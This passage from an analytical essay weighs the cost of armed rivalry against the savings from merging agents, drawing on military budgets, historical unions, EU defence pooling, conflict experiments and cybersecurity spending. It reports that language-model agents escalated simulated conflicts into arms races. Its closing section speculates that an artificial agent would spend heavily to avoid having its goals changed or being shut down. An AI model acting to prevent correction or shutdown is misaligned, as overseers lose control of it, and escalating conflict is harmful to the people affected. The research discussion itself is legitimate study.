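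This is broadly what the models predict for rivals that grow together, but the evidence that they explain it is weak because many other things changed at the same time. Empires broke up, states formed permanent alliances, and the United States took over much of the defence of Europe and Japan. Germany's burden rose almost twelvefold in the five years after 1933, far too quickly for economic growth to be the cause. Political changes of this size could easily hide a modest effect of capability.

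Governments also sometimes set military spending as a fixed share of output. In 2014, NATO members agreed to aim to spend 2% of their output on defence by 2024. In 2025, they agreed on 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% of output for core military spending and the rest for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and preparing civilians for emergencies. NATO (2026) reported after a summit in July that the total was already around 4%. A state that follows such a rule spends more as its output grows, even if its enemies become no stronger. Military spending may therefore have stayed a steady share of output partly because of these budgeting habits, and not only because deterrence required it.

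When military spending is compared with surplus domestic product, the output left over after basic subsistence, poor states have much heavier burdens than shares of GDP suggest. Our World in Data's *Military spending as a share of GDP* (2025) presents a dataset by Barnum and colleagues that makes this comparison. Suppose people need $1,000 a year to survive, and two states each spend 2% of their output on arms. A state that produces $1,500 per person spends 6% of its surplus, while one that produces $50,000 per person spends just over 2%. Economic growth can therefore make it easier to spend the same share of output on arms, especially when a country is escaping from poverty.

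Military spending has fallen much more steeply as a share of government budgets, but this measure is misleading. Eloranta and Hoffman report that defence took between 62% and 89% of English government spending in the eighteenth century, and still more than 60% in peaceful years such as 1730 and 1770. It took about 30% of the central budgets of the great powers in 1870–1913, and SIPRI's world average for 2025 is 6.9% of all government spending. The main reason for the fall is that budgets have grown much larger, as governments now also pay for schools, hospitals and pensions.

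### What budgets count and leave out

Merging with a neighbour would not end all of a state's military spending, because the state would still have to deal with its own rebels. Somalia's army mainly fights al-Shabab, an Islamist group inside the country, and Nigeria's military spending rose by 55% in 2025, largely because of insurgencies and extremist violence. Governments may also buy warships for prestige or use arms contracts to support their industries. Türkiye put 22% of its military spending in 2025 into a special fund for domestic arms companies.

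Even military spending on foreign policy can have several inseparable purposes. The United States aims both to preserve its dominance in the Western Hemisphere and to deter China in the Pacific, and the same submarine can serve either aim. Separating these purposes matters because arms limits could save much of what states spend on winning disputes, but not what deterrence requires.

Other costs of rivalry never appear in the budget, and conscription is the clearest case. Suppose a state drafts 200,000 people who could each have earned $30,000 a year and pays them $5,000 each. The budget records $1 billion, but the country gives up civilian work worth $6 billion. Switching from conscripts to well-paid volunteers could therefore raise the recorded cost of armed peace while lowering its real cost.

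SIPRI's definition of military spending includes soldiers' pensions and military research but leaves out civil defence, veterans' benefits and the destruction of old weapons. Secrecy creates further gaps. About 79% of Russia's national defence budget for 2025 was in a classified category, and Iran pays for parts of its missile and drone programmes with oil revenue outside its official military budget. SIPRI's regional totals exclude North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, among others.

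The figures are uncertain even for open societies. MP-IDSA's *The 2026 NATO Summit in Ankara* says that all 32 NATO members met the old 2% target in 2025. By SIPRI's method, only 23 did. NATO's estimate of Canada's spending was $5 billion higher than SIPRI's, and NATO did not publish a breakdown of the difference. The new target may widen such gaps, because it gives members a reason to relabel civilian projects as military spending. Italy reportedly tried to count the cost of a bridge to Sicily towards the target.

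Rivalry also distorts trade and research. Suppose a country makes a component at home for $120 to avoid depending on a rival that would sell it for $100. The extra $20 is a cost of armed peace, but consumers pay it through higher prices, so it does not appear in any defence budget. Defence budgets include the salaries of engineers who design missiles, but not the value of the civilian inventions those engineers might have made. Military research can also lead to useful civilian technology. Eloranta and Hoffman credit centuries of European rivalry with rapid productivity growth in the arms industry and with better public finance. No one has a reliable estimate of the net effect.

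These errors could make the 2.5% figure too high or too low, so it is not a reliable upper or lower bound on what states could save by uniting. Hidden costs are probably large for states that rely on conscripts or avoid trading with their enemies, and domestic uses of the military are probably large for states with civil conflicts and no serious foreign rival.

### The wider cost of rearmament

The cost of armed peace varies because states build up their forces when relations worsen. *Rearming for deterrence and war* (Kiel Institute, 2025) describes the current build-up in NATO countries as one of the largest in Western industrialised countries in 150 years. In data for 22 countries, the Kiel Institute found 113 build-ups between 1870 and 2020, excluding those of the world wars. On average, they lasted five years and raised military spending by 1.5% of output.

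The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) finds faster and larger increases. In a typical build-up, spending rises by 2.7% of output within two and a half years, and governments borrow about two-thirds of the money. The analysis covers 164 countries since the Second World War, including many poorer ones, which may explain some of the difference. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) describes the increase as broadly similar to what NATO members need to reach 5% of output.

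Military spending may not shrink the economy as a whole in the short run. The IMF estimates that each extra dollar of defence spending raises output by about a dollar on average, though the effect varies widely. *Guns and Growth* (Ilzetzki, 2025) likewise reports broad agreement that output rises to cover at least part of a build-up.

The arms still have a cost. If the additional output is weapons, people have worked more without having more to consume, and the government could have employed them to build something useful. The expansion also depends on idle workers and factories. Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills estimated that each pound Britain spent on rearmament in the 1930s raised output by only 30 to 80 pence, even though unemployment was high, so it displaced 20 to 70 pence of other spending.

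The effects on public finances last longer. The IMF finds that government debt rises by about 7% of output within three years of the start of a build-up, and by 14% in wartime. *Guns and Butter* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2026) finds that debt later falls but taxes stay higher for 15 years or more. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so they cost the economy more than the government collects.

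Researchers disagree about what governments give up when they rearm. Marzian and Trebesch find little evidence that governments cut social spending, whereas the IMF finds that social spending falls during wartime build-ups. Britain has recently cut foreign aid to pay for defence. If governments usually pay by raising taxes, most of the burden falls on private consumption and investment, and a comparison of military and social budgets would not include it.

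War costs the countries where it takes place more than peacetime military spending does. Balima and colleagues estimate that output in those countries falls by about 3% when a major conflict begins and by about 7% within five years. But states, including those that never fight, pay a peacetime burden of 2.5% every year.

Borrowing also affects the best time to merge. If a build-up adds debt worth 7% of output and the interest rate is 3%, the interest is about 0.2% of output a year. Two states that merged after such a build-up could disband the forces they had aimed at each other, but they would still owe the debt.

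## Unions and pooled defence in history

Military spending fell after the Cold War, but the main rivals never merged. Some earlier rivals did merge, and comparing their armies before and after is a more direct, though much rougher, test of how much merging saves.

### Hamilton's forecast for America

Alexander Hamilton, a leading advocate of the proposed federal constitution, argued in *The Federalist 8* (1787) that the American states would arm against each other if they did not unite. Because the states had no border fortresses and distrusted permanent armies, he expected the populous ones to overrun their smaller neighbours easily at first but struggle to keep what they took. In Fearon's terms, the offensive advantage would be high and the value of conquest low.

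Hamilton did not expect this to last. He thought the weaker states would be the first to build standing armies and fortifications, to make up for their smaller populations. Their larger neighbours would soon copy them to avoid being at a disadvantage, and before long every part of the country would have military establishments like those of Europe. Hamilton conceded that European armies had one great benefit. They made sudden conquest impracticable, so wars there had become a matter of taking and retaking towns.

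Hamilton worried most about the political cost. He thought that a country in constant danger relies on its soldiers, gives more power to its executive and gradually accepts military rule. Britain had escaped this because, protected by the sea, it needed only a small army at home. A united America could enjoy the same advantage, since Europe was far away and the nearby European colonies were too weak to be dangerous.

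### What happened after 1789

The states had not yet built the armies that Hamilton feared. Legends of America's *Military & Government in the Formative Years* explains that Congress preferred to rely on militias after the War of Independence, partly because a permanent army would be expensive. At best, therefore, the union prevented a large military burden rather than removing one, like agents in the earlier models that merge before building any lasting weapons.

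Taxes rose after the union. The table shows five-year averages, in dollars per head at 1840 prices, from the encyclopedia article *Taxation, Public Finance, and Public Debt*.

| | 1790 | 1795 | 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal taxes | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.34 |
| Virginia's taxes | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Massachusetts's taxes | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Federal plus Virginia | 1.46 | 1.29 | 1.63 |
| Federal plus Massachusetts | 0.66 | 1.22 | 1.60 |

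Debt payments and the military dominated the federal budget, but much of the debt came from the War of Independence. In 1790 the federal government took over what the states still owed for that war, so part of the rise in federal taxes paid for debts that state taxes would otherwise have had to cover. These figures therefore don't show by themselves that union made defence more expensive.

Later federal spending depended heavily on foreign wars. *Expenditures, Federal* puts total spending at $3.1 million in 1791, when it covered the army, interest, pensions, diplomacy and salaries. Spending averaged $23.9 million a year in 1811–1820, a decade that included a war with Britain.

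Wallis's *Government Finance and Employment* gives a better guide to the peacetime burden. In 1840, American governments at all levels raised $3.60 per head, or 4.0% of national output. The federal government raised $1.50 of this, about 1.7% of output. Even if it had spent all of that on the military, the burden would have been little more than half the 3.1% that the great powers averaged in 1870–1913. If separate American states would have armed as heavily as those powers, the union was saving at least 1.4% of output a year.

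No one can know whether the American states would have armed against each other had they stayed separate. According to an article in American Heritage, Hegel attributed America's lack of a strong central state to its isolation, which made a standing army unnecessary. Hamilton's argument relies on both isolation and union. Distance from Europe would not have helped states that feared each other, and union would not have kept the army small if a great power had been next door. The United States had both advantages, so its history doesn't show how much each one mattered.

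### Britain, Germany and Japan

England and Scotland were rivals for centuries, and in the 1560s England spent about £130,000 on new ramparts at Berwick, the main fortress on the border. The border lost most of its military importance in 1603, when the Scottish king inherited the English throne and reduced the garrison. The two countries still had separate parliaments and armies. In 1704, the Scottish parliament claimed the right to choose a different monarch from England's, which could have made the border dangerous again. The full union of 1707 removed that danger.

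The union of England and Scotland did not lead to a smaller army. In 1699, a year of peace, England kept 7,000 soldiers at home and Scotland about 3,000. By the 1730s, also mostly peaceful, Great Britain kept about 18,000. France was still a powerful rival, and it supported the Jacobites, who wanted to restore the exiled royal family and launched major risings in Scotland in 1715 and 1745. Britain was no longer defending the old border, but it was paying for forts farther north, including one near Inverness on which the government spent about £200,000 after the second rising.

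The borders between German states were dangerous until just before unification. Prussia fought Austria and most of the larger German states in 1866. Five years later, Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg, which had all sided with Austria, joined Prussia in one empire. They never fought each other again, although Bavaria kept command of its own army in peacetime.

The new German Empire kept about 1% of its population under arms, roughly the proportion that Prussia had reached in the 1860s. An 1874 law set the army at just over 400,000 men, and by 1914 it had about 800,000, a slightly larger share of a much larger population. The empire faced France, which had lost Alsace and Lorraine to it in 1871, and later an alliance between France and Russia. Unification ended the danger of war between Prussia and Bavaria but also alarmed Germany's neighbours. France carried a heavier military burden than Germany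 over the following decades.

Japan had fewer outside enemies, so a fall in military costs should be easier to see there. After the unification that Bressler and colleagues describe, the Tokugawa family ruled largely in peace from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s. In 1615, the new rulers ordered the warlords to demolish all but one castle in each domain. The country no longer needed anything like the army of 250,000 that Hideyoshi had commanded in 1590.

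Much of the cost remained in other forms. The domains kept their own warriors, the samurai, who with their families made up about 6% of the population and received hereditary pay even in peacetime. From 1635, the warlords also had to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and leave their families there as hostages. The journeys and the Edo households consumed a large part of many domains' budgets. This spending helped prevent rebellion, so it was part of the cost of keeping the country united. The government that replaced the Tokugawa spent roughly a third of its revenue on samurai pay until it abolished the payments in 1876.

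### Why total spending can mislead

States often unite because they face a common enemy, so their total military spending may rise just as they stop arming against each other. Suppose two states each spend 2 units on defence against the other and 1 unit against an outsider, for a total of 6. The outsider then grows stronger, and holding it off takes 7 units instead of 2. The states unite in response and stop guarding against each other, so their joint spending rises from 6 to 7. If they had stayed separate, it would have risen to 11. The union therefore saved 4 units, even though comparing budgets before and after it would show an increase of 1.

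Germany may fit this pattern even though its army grew. A Prussia that had to prepare for war with Bavaria as well as France might have needed even more soldiers, but nobody can observe how many.

Trust can cause the opposite mistake, which is to underestimate how much a union saves. States that are willing to unite have often stopped fearing each other already, so the union has little defence spending left to cut. A study of England and Scotland that began in 1700 would miss most of what the two countries had saved at Berwick since 1603 by sharing a king, without merging their governments. Such cases reveal little about what deeply suspicious rivals would gain if they could merge.

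These histories are better evidence that unions can demilitarise an internal frontier than of how much this saves. The British, German and American unions all removed most of the forces their members might have kept against each other. But none provides a reliable figure for the saving, because each faced different outside threats before and after unification.

### What separate European forces cost

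The members of the European Union don't arm against each other, but almost all of them have their own armed forces. Research on pooling these forces therefore measures a different benefit of merging, which is cheaper defence against outsiders.

*Improving the quality of European defence spending* (Centrone and Fernandes, 2024), a study for the European Parliament's research service, estimates that the lack of deeper defence cooperation costs EU members €18–57 billion a year. This is 6–20% of the €290 billion they spent on defence in 2023, or about 0.1–0.3% of their economic output.

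The estimate uses a method called data envelopment analysis, which compares each country with those that achieve the most for their money. Suppose one country can deploy 1,000 soldiers on a certain budget and another only 600. If costs rise in proportion to the number of soldiers, the second country could have deployed its 600 for 40% less. The study treats such gaps as inefficiency, and assumes that cooperation would close them partly in its lower estimate and fully in its upper one.

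The largest potential saving is in troops. Centrone and Fernandes calculate that EU members could deploy as many troops as they do now with 49% fewer resources, saving €45.3 billion a year. In a more cautious scenario, a 30% increase in deployments saves €11.2 billion. They found similar patterns using a broader index of military capability.

But deployment is a poor measure of deterrence. Only about 3% of EU members' soldiers are deployed at any time, and a country may keep its army at home to discourage an invasion, so an army that deters perfectly can look wasteful. The method also can't show that cooperation would close the gap. Some countries may get less for their money because of high wages, difficult terrain or poor management, and a common army would not necessarily solve these problems.

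The evidence on equipment is more concrete. Seven EU members paid between €131 million and €203 million for each American F-35A fighter, though some contracts included more spare parts or training than others. If all of them had paid the lowest price, they would have saved €10.3 billion. Extrapolating from data on four countries, Centrone and Fernandes also estimate that EU members could save €3.2 billion a year by meeting the target they set in 2007 of buying 35% of their equipment jointly with other European countries.

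Draghi's report on the EU economy, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), gives more examples of duplication. European countries have twelve types of battle tank, while the United States has one. EU members sent Ukraine ten types of howitzer from their stocks, which caused its forces serious supply problems. Joint European purchases made up only 18% of equipment spending in 2022, about half of the target. In *Building a common market for European defence*, Clapp, Höflmayr and Vambrie (2025) also blame the fragmentation on differing national regulations and protectionism.

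Estimates of the total cost vary widely:

- The European Parliament's *Cost of Non-Europe Report* (2013) cautiously put it at €26 billion a year, but Shephard Media reports that the upper end of its range was €130 billion.
- EPRS's *EU external policy*, from the Parliament's research service, estimated that less duplication would save €22 billion a year.
- IAI (2013), an Italian research institute, cited estimates of up to €120 billion but warned that many of the costs are confidential, unknown or impossible to calculate.
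- The European Parliament's *Tackling barriers to the single market for defence*, a resolution, attributes to the Draghi report an estimate of up to 30% of annual defence spending. At the 2023 level, that would be €87 billion.

The higher figures are hard to reconcile with experience of joint projects. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) finds that these projects are often late, over budget and poorly designed. One reason is that each government wants its own companies to get work in proportion to what it pays. A single government buying for all of Europe could choose the best supplier, but it might still face pressure to spread contracts among the regions.

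Relying on fewer suppliers also has drawbacks. Draghi reports that the American defence industry shrank from 51 main companies to five after 1990, with the government's encouragement. The Pentagon now opposes further mergers because they would weaken competition and discourage innovation. Some of Europe's apparent duplication may therefore be useful competition, or insurance against the failure of one design.

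Countries could get much of the saving on equipment without uniting if they agreed on a design and bought it together, as several did with the A330 tanker aircraft, whose operating and maintenance costs they also share. They would have to give up much more to replace 27 national command structures. According to TRENDS Research's *EU in Focus* (2026), many governments want to keep control of defence, and proposals for a European army often seem politically unrealistic. The EU has therefore concentrated on joint purchases and expanding its arms industry.

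### Carney's world of fortresses

The same reasoning applies to more than arms. In *Davos 2026*, a speech to the World Economic Forum, Canada's prime minister warned that "a world of fortresses will be poorer, more fragile and less sustainable" (Carney, 2026). Great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and other countries were trying to secure their own food, energy and critical minerals in response. Carney compared this to buying insurance and argued that countries could share the cost, because investing in resilience together is cheaper than each building its own fortress.

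Carney gave no estimate of the saving and did not propose a union. He recommended different coalitions for different problems, such as buyers' clubs for critical minerals. Canada had agreed to join the EU's defence procurement scheme, but it would still double its own defence spending by the end of the decade. He also warned that close ties can let a stronger partner exploit a weaker one's dependence. A merger could in principle remove this danger by leaving no separate partner to exploit, while a coalition lets a country leave if the others mistreat it.

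### The American Civil War

The American union is also the main counterexample to the case for merging. For seventy years, it kept the border between the northern and southern states free of opposing armies. In 1860, the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers, most of them in the West. Then eleven slave states seceded, and roughly 700,000 soldiers died in the four-year war that followed.

Wallis's figures give some idea of the Civil War's financial cost. The national debt rose from $5 million in 1841 to $2,436 million in 1870, about 30% of a year's output. Federal revenue rose from $3.32 per head in 1860 to $9.82 in 1870, partly because prices were higher. The debt is only a fraction of the war's cost, because it excludes what the federal government paid from taxes, everything the Confederacy spent, the destruction of property and the value of the lives lost.

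If the American union had saved 2% of output on arms every year from 1789 to 1861, the savings would add up to about 1.4 years of output. This overstates the benefit, because the economy was far smaller in 1789 than in 1861, so the early savings were worth much less in dollars. A civil war that cost the two sides more than this would have cancelled all the savings. A small annual saving can therefore justify a merger only if the risk of a violent break-up is low.

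But the separate states might also have fought, perhaps sooner and more often, as Hamilton expected. A fair assessment would compare the Civil War with the wars and armies that the union prevented, but nobody knows how large those would have been.

The US Constitution was a compromise between free and slave states, but it did not replace them with a single agent. Each state kept its own government and militia, and slaveholders had a strong interest in preserving slavery. As the free states grew, southern leaders feared losing control of federal policy on slavery, and they could still use their state governments to organise an army. The seceding states seized federal forts and arsenals within their borders.

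The union had removed the armed frontier and the ready forces that might have made each side more cautious, but it had left in place the parties that might one day want the frontier back. Under Dai's proposal, neither original AI would survive as a separate party able to withdraw. The Civil War is therefore stronger evidence against unions whose members can still act alone than against a complete merger. It does show how much can go wrong when agents believe they have merged but can still fight.

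If the Confederacy had survived, two hostile states would have shared a land border well over a thousand miles long, much as Hamilton had feared. After the Union won, the federal government disbanded most of its wartime army, and by 1890 the national debt had fallen to $1,122 million. The reunited country again had the lightest military burden of any great power.

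## Experiments with people and with AI agents

An experimenter can put people in the same situation many times and change one condition, whereas historians cannot observe what Prussia would have spent on arms in the nineteenth century if Bavaria had stayed independent. In the standard design, players divide an endowment of time, tokens or money between production and arms. Production determines how much there is to share, and arms determine who gets it. The players take home what they earn, so arming costs them real money. Abbink, who surveyed the first fifteen or so economics experiments on conflict, sees control over the conditions as the laboratory's strength and its artificial setting as its weakness.

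### Arming when no one can settle

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 people. The players met in pairs, and each split an endowment between producing and fighting over the joint output. When the rules made fighting more effective, people produced less, as the theory predicts.

The experiments also tested the "paradox of power", the prediction that the poorer side in a contest often catches up because it has more reason to fight. Suppose one player has 70 units of resources and the other has 30, and each one's share of the output is proportional to its arms. Both do best by spending 25 on arms. They then produce 50 units between them and get 25 each. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) explain in *The Paradox of Power* that the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough.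 In the laboratory, the gap in incomes shrank under some of the rules.

This affects the terms on which unequal agents would merge. If the two players in the example merged and divided the 100 units in proportion to what each brought, the richer would gain 45 units and the poorer only 5. The poorer player has a heavy burden, but it also gets something for its arms, so it would probably want more than a proportional share.

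Larger groups find it harder to defend themselves. In Duffy and Kim (2003), *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, groups of ten students played thirty rounds. In each round, players chose to be predators, who spend all their time stealing, or producers, who divide their time between production and defence. Duffy and Kim made stealing so effective that producing was the better choice only if producers spent, on average, more than about 77% of their time on defence (3.4 hours for each hour of production).

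In three of the six sessions, an eleventh player acted as the state. This player chose how much time every producer had to spend on defence, and earned the same as a producer. The table compares the predictions with the results of the last ten rounds.

| | Predators out of ten, predicted | Observed | Producers' time spent on defence, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No state | 7 | just over 7 | 70% | 56% |
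| State | 0 | 0.6 | 80% | 79% |

The state makes producers spend more time on defence but reduces the total time the group spends on conflict. Without a state, the theory predicts that the seven predators spend all their time on conflict and the three producers spend 70% of theirs, or 91% of the group's time in total. With a state, it predicts 80%, so output should more than double. Actual earnings rose by less, from an average of $28.60 to $34.95. Producers without a state had spent less time on defence than predicted, so they had more time to produce, and the players in charge of the state took about ten rounds to settle on 80%.

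But low defence was risky. In one session without a state, producers spent only 29% of their time on defence in the last ten rounds. Twice in that session, all ten players became predators in the same round, so nobody produced anything.

All three players who acted as the state later tried lowering defence to 70%, hoping to cut it further if the others kept producing. Each time, between four and eight of the ten players turned to predation. The 80% level is therefore like the war constraint in Fearon's model. A common authority over defence could stop the stealing, but it had to maintain defence while its members were still free to steal. A single agent made from all ten would not need this defence because it would have no separate members to guard against.

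The 80% follows from the number 3.4, which Duffy and Kim chose, so it is weak evidence of the burden of armed peace outside the laboratory. Experiments like this are much better evidence of how behaviour changes with the rules than of the size of that burden.

### Arming when players can settle

Armed peace appears in experiments where players buy arms first and then decide whether to fight. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues paired 108 people to compete for a prize of 100 units per round. Each player bought up to five units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and chose to share the prize or fight. If both chose to share, they split the prize in proportion to the arms each had bought.

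A match lasted four rounds on average, and the first-round decision applied throughout. Players at peace had to pay for arms in every round. After a fight, the winner kept what remained of the prize in every round and paid nothing more for arms.

Smith and colleagues varied the price of arms and the damage from fighting. In some matches a fight always destroyed a tenth of the prize, and in others it destroyed a tenth for each unit of arms either side had bought.

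| Damage from a fight | Price of a unit | Units per player, predicted | Units per player, observed | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with arms | 10 | 2 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Grows with arms | 30 | 1 | 2.0 | 55% |
| Fixed | 10 | 5 | 3.9 | 72% |
| Fixed | 30 | 3 | 2.7 | 70% |

In the first row, where peace was most common, the average player bought about three units of arms. At that level, two players at peace spend 60 of every 100 units they share on arms. Each can expect to earn 80 over four rounds, compared with 120 at the predicted level of arms and 200 if neither armed. Players who chose peace probably bought about as many arms as those who chose to fight, because Smith and colleagues found no relation between how much players armed and whether they fought when damage grew with arms.

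People chose peace less often when it cost more. When the price of arms tripled from 10 to 30, players in the second row bought fewer units but spent twice as much, and the share of choices to fight rose from 38% to 55%. This fits Coe's argument that an expensive peace can cause war. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because Smith and colleagues rounded negative earnings up to zero, which gave players less to fear from a reckless choice. When arms were expensive, players had negative earnings about 30% of the time before rounding.

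McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the effect of a longer horizon. Each of their 72 students had to pay a fixed 30 units for arms in the first round, and again in every later round if the pair was at peace. Two players who shared the prize of 100 therefore earned 20 each per round. A fight destroyed 30 units of the prize in the first round, and a random draw then gave one player the whole prize in every later round, when neither player spent anything more on arms. The table also shows what each player would have earned if neither had needed arms.

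| Chance of another round | Expected earnings at peace | Expected earnings from a fight | Earnings if no one needed arms | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 50 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 100 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 200 | 66% | 8% |

The players became much more willing to fight once the match was likely to continue. In theory, they should switch from peace to fighting when the chance of another round passes one in three. A further increase in that chance, from 50% to 75%, made little difference, although it greatly raised the reward for winning.

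Patience therefore made peace less likely, as it does in Fearon's model. McBride and Skaperdas took their three probabilities from Pedro Dal Bó's experiment on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which people cooperated more when they were more likely to meet again. Those players could retaliate in a later round, but the loser of a fight in the arms game cannot. Agents with long horizons would also gain the most from merging. In the last row, a merger that cost nothing would be worth 120 units more to each player than armed peace, and 45 more than a fight.

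### Settling before anyone arms

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, had players bargain before spending anything on the contest, rather than after. Two players competed for a prize of 60 units, and one could first offer to pay the other to withdraw. If the offer was binding and the other accepted, the first player got the prize and neither spent anything on fighting. Such a deal is closer to a merger than the armed settlements are, because it ends the rivalry before the costs begin.

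Without bargaining, the players spent an average of 29.3 units each on the contest, leaving the pair with 1.4 of the 60 units. Binding offers prevented 68% of the contests and left the pair with 42.8 units on average.

The remaining contests are harder to explain. A player who expected both sides to spend rationally should have accepted any offer above 15 units. The average offer was 26.2 units, yet players rejected about a third of them. Rejected offers averaged 23.3 units, while players who went on to fight earned only about 3.5. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning, and that others refuse to let a rival profit from a bargaining position gained by chance. People who made low offers were also more likely to reject offers. Large savings may therefore not bring about a merger if one side considers the terms unfair.

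Non-binding offers helped a little, although in theory they should have been useless because the recipient could take the money and fight anyway. With these offers, 14% of pairs avoided a contest, and the others spent less on theirs, about 24 units each. Pairs kept 18.7 units on average. Some of this saving may have come from the goodwill that an offer signalled. Agents who can't write enforceable agreements might still reduce their arms somewhat, though binding agreements saved more than twice as much in this experiment.

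Joining forces with only some rivals may not help. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* describes an experiment in which people could use their resources to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. In one version, they could also form groups and pool their resources. The groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse. This fits the models of contests among many agents, in which the largest savings come only when every rival joins.

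### Why people spend more than theory predicts

In Kimbrough and Sheremeta's contest without bargaining, two players compete for a prize of 60 units. The theory predicts that each will spend 15 units, but the players spent nearly twice that. People in such experiments typically spend between 50% and 200% more than predicted, which in this contest would be between 22.5 and 45 units each. At the top of that range, the two players together would spend 90 units, which is 30 more than the prize is worth. Spending tends to fall as people gain experience, but it usually stays above the prediction.

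One explanation is that people make mistakes or misjudge their chances of winning. Another is that they enjoy victory itself. In experiments by Roman Sheremeta, people even spent money in contests for a prize worth nothing. If mistakes are the cause, an artificial agent that calculated well might spend close to the theoretical level. If people spend more because they enjoy winning, better calculation would not reduce spending, and an agent's spending would depend on whether it had acquired a similar taste.

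People also overspend less consistently than the usual figures suggest. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people bought more arms than predicted where the theory predicted one or two units, but fewer where it predicted three or five. Players could buy between zero and five units, so random errors would pull the average towards the middle. Producers in Duffy and Kim's experiment underspent on defence that protected other producers as well as themselves. It would therefore be wrong to simply double the burden predicted by a theoretical model.

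Fear can make people arm even when no one has anything to gain by attacking. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, gave pairs of players a series of small lotteries that paid between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars per round. In each of twelve rounds, a player could buy a "rocket" for one dollar. The player with more rockets could then pay $1.50 to destroy the other's past earnings and nearly all their future ones. If the two had equal numbers, an attack ruined both. Attackers gained nothing, so players who cared only about money would never attack or buy a rocket.

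Decades earlier, Pilisuk (1984), *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, had described a similar game in which players could ask to inspect each other's arms or launch a surprise attack. Abbink and colleagues compared a basic game with three variations. When players could not see how many rockets their opponent had, they attacked much less often but did not buy significantly fewer rockets. When one player started with half a rocket more, so that the two could never be equal, attacks became far more common.

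In the remaining variation, the players earned their money by bargaining with each other, so an attack also destroyed the attacker's opportunities to trade. Trade made attacks less likely but did not necessarily prevent an arms race. A player who bought a rocket in every round would have spent between 29% and 59% of what the lotteries paid in the basic game. Trading partners may therefore remain at peace and still pay for weapons, a cost that Dai's comparison between trading and merging omits.

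The stakes in all these experiments were small. Players typically earned $20 to $35 for an hour or two, and at worst they earned less. Agents whose survival was at risk might arm more heavily, or be more willing to accept an unequal settlement.

### Language models as players

Language models can play longer and more complicated games than people will sit through in a laboratory. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers try to conquer as much territory as they can. In the new version, players score points each year for every supply centre they control beyond the number of military units they keep, so a player with five centres and three units scores two points that year. The number of units that players keep in peacetime therefore directly measures the burden of staying armed.

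Players can talk before they move, so they can negotiate disarmament. Agents based on the best language models of the time achieved high total welfare, but opponents could exploit them, which is the difficulty that the war constraint describes.

A simulation with more warlike options had a less peaceful result. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues used language models to run eight imaginary nations that could negotiate, trade, build up their forces or attack. All five models escalated conflicts, even from a neutral starting point, and tended to fall into arms races.

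The contrast may come as much from the set-up as from the models. *Welfare Diplomacy* rewards players for every unit they do without, whereas the simulated nations had looser goals and no such score. Language models are also trained on many accounts of wars and arms races, so a model told that it leads a nuclear power may imitate the leaders in those accounts instead of working out what would serve its goals. Duffy and Kim guarded against a similar problem with human players by calling predators "Type A players" and never mentioning theft. Running the same game with and without military language would show how much of a model's arming comes from the incentives.

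Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the amounts those models spent on arms are a poor guide to what current models would spend. The players also had no way to merge.

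## Security spending in today's computer networks

An artificial agent would run on computers, and anyone who broke into them might take its resources, change its goals or shut it down. Part of its defence spending would therefore resemble what companies and governments already spend on computer security. They remove flaws from their software, limit who can reach each machine, watch for intruders and keep backups. Each organisation does much of this for itself, and the work never ends because new software brings new flaws.

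Most intruders today want money or secrets, and their victims can usually restore their systems and carry on. Companies therefore accept some losses instead of paying to prevent every break-in. An agent that could lose everything in one attack would probably spend a larger share of its resources on defence than companies do today.

### What organisations spend

The market research company Gartner (2025) forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. This consisted of $106 billion for software, $84 billion for services and $23 billion for network security (ITVARnews, *Gartner forecasts worldwide end user spending on information security*, 2025). The total is about 0.2% of world output and a fourteenth of SIPRI's estimate of world military spending that year. Gartner later forecast $247.5 billion for 2026 and $276.1 billion for 2027 (Software Strategies Blog).

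Security accounted for about 4% of the $5.4 trillion that Gartner expected the world to spend on information technology in 2025. That total includes household phones and internet connections, so the share inside companies is larger. A 2025 survey by IANS Research and Artico Search found that security made up about 11% of companies' technology budgets. These budgets also cover the wages of security staff, which Gartner's security figure leaves out.

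Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast*, expect security spending to grow by 10% a year until 2029. If that rate continued and world output grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, security's share of output would double in about fifteen years. Spending could grow this quickly even if attackers weren't gaining the advantage. Gartner expects companies' own use of AI to increase spending, as well as attackers' use of it, and a company that moves more of its business onto computers has more to protect.

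### How much of this a merger would end

Gartner's categories sort spending by product, not by the attacker it guards against, so they do not show how much two organisations would save by merging. Estimating that saving would take a breakdown like this invented one, in which two companies with linked networks each spend 10 units a year on security. Each spends 6 units on protecting its own machines, 3 on a monitoring centre that could watch twice as many machines, and 1 on checking and restricting the other company's access.

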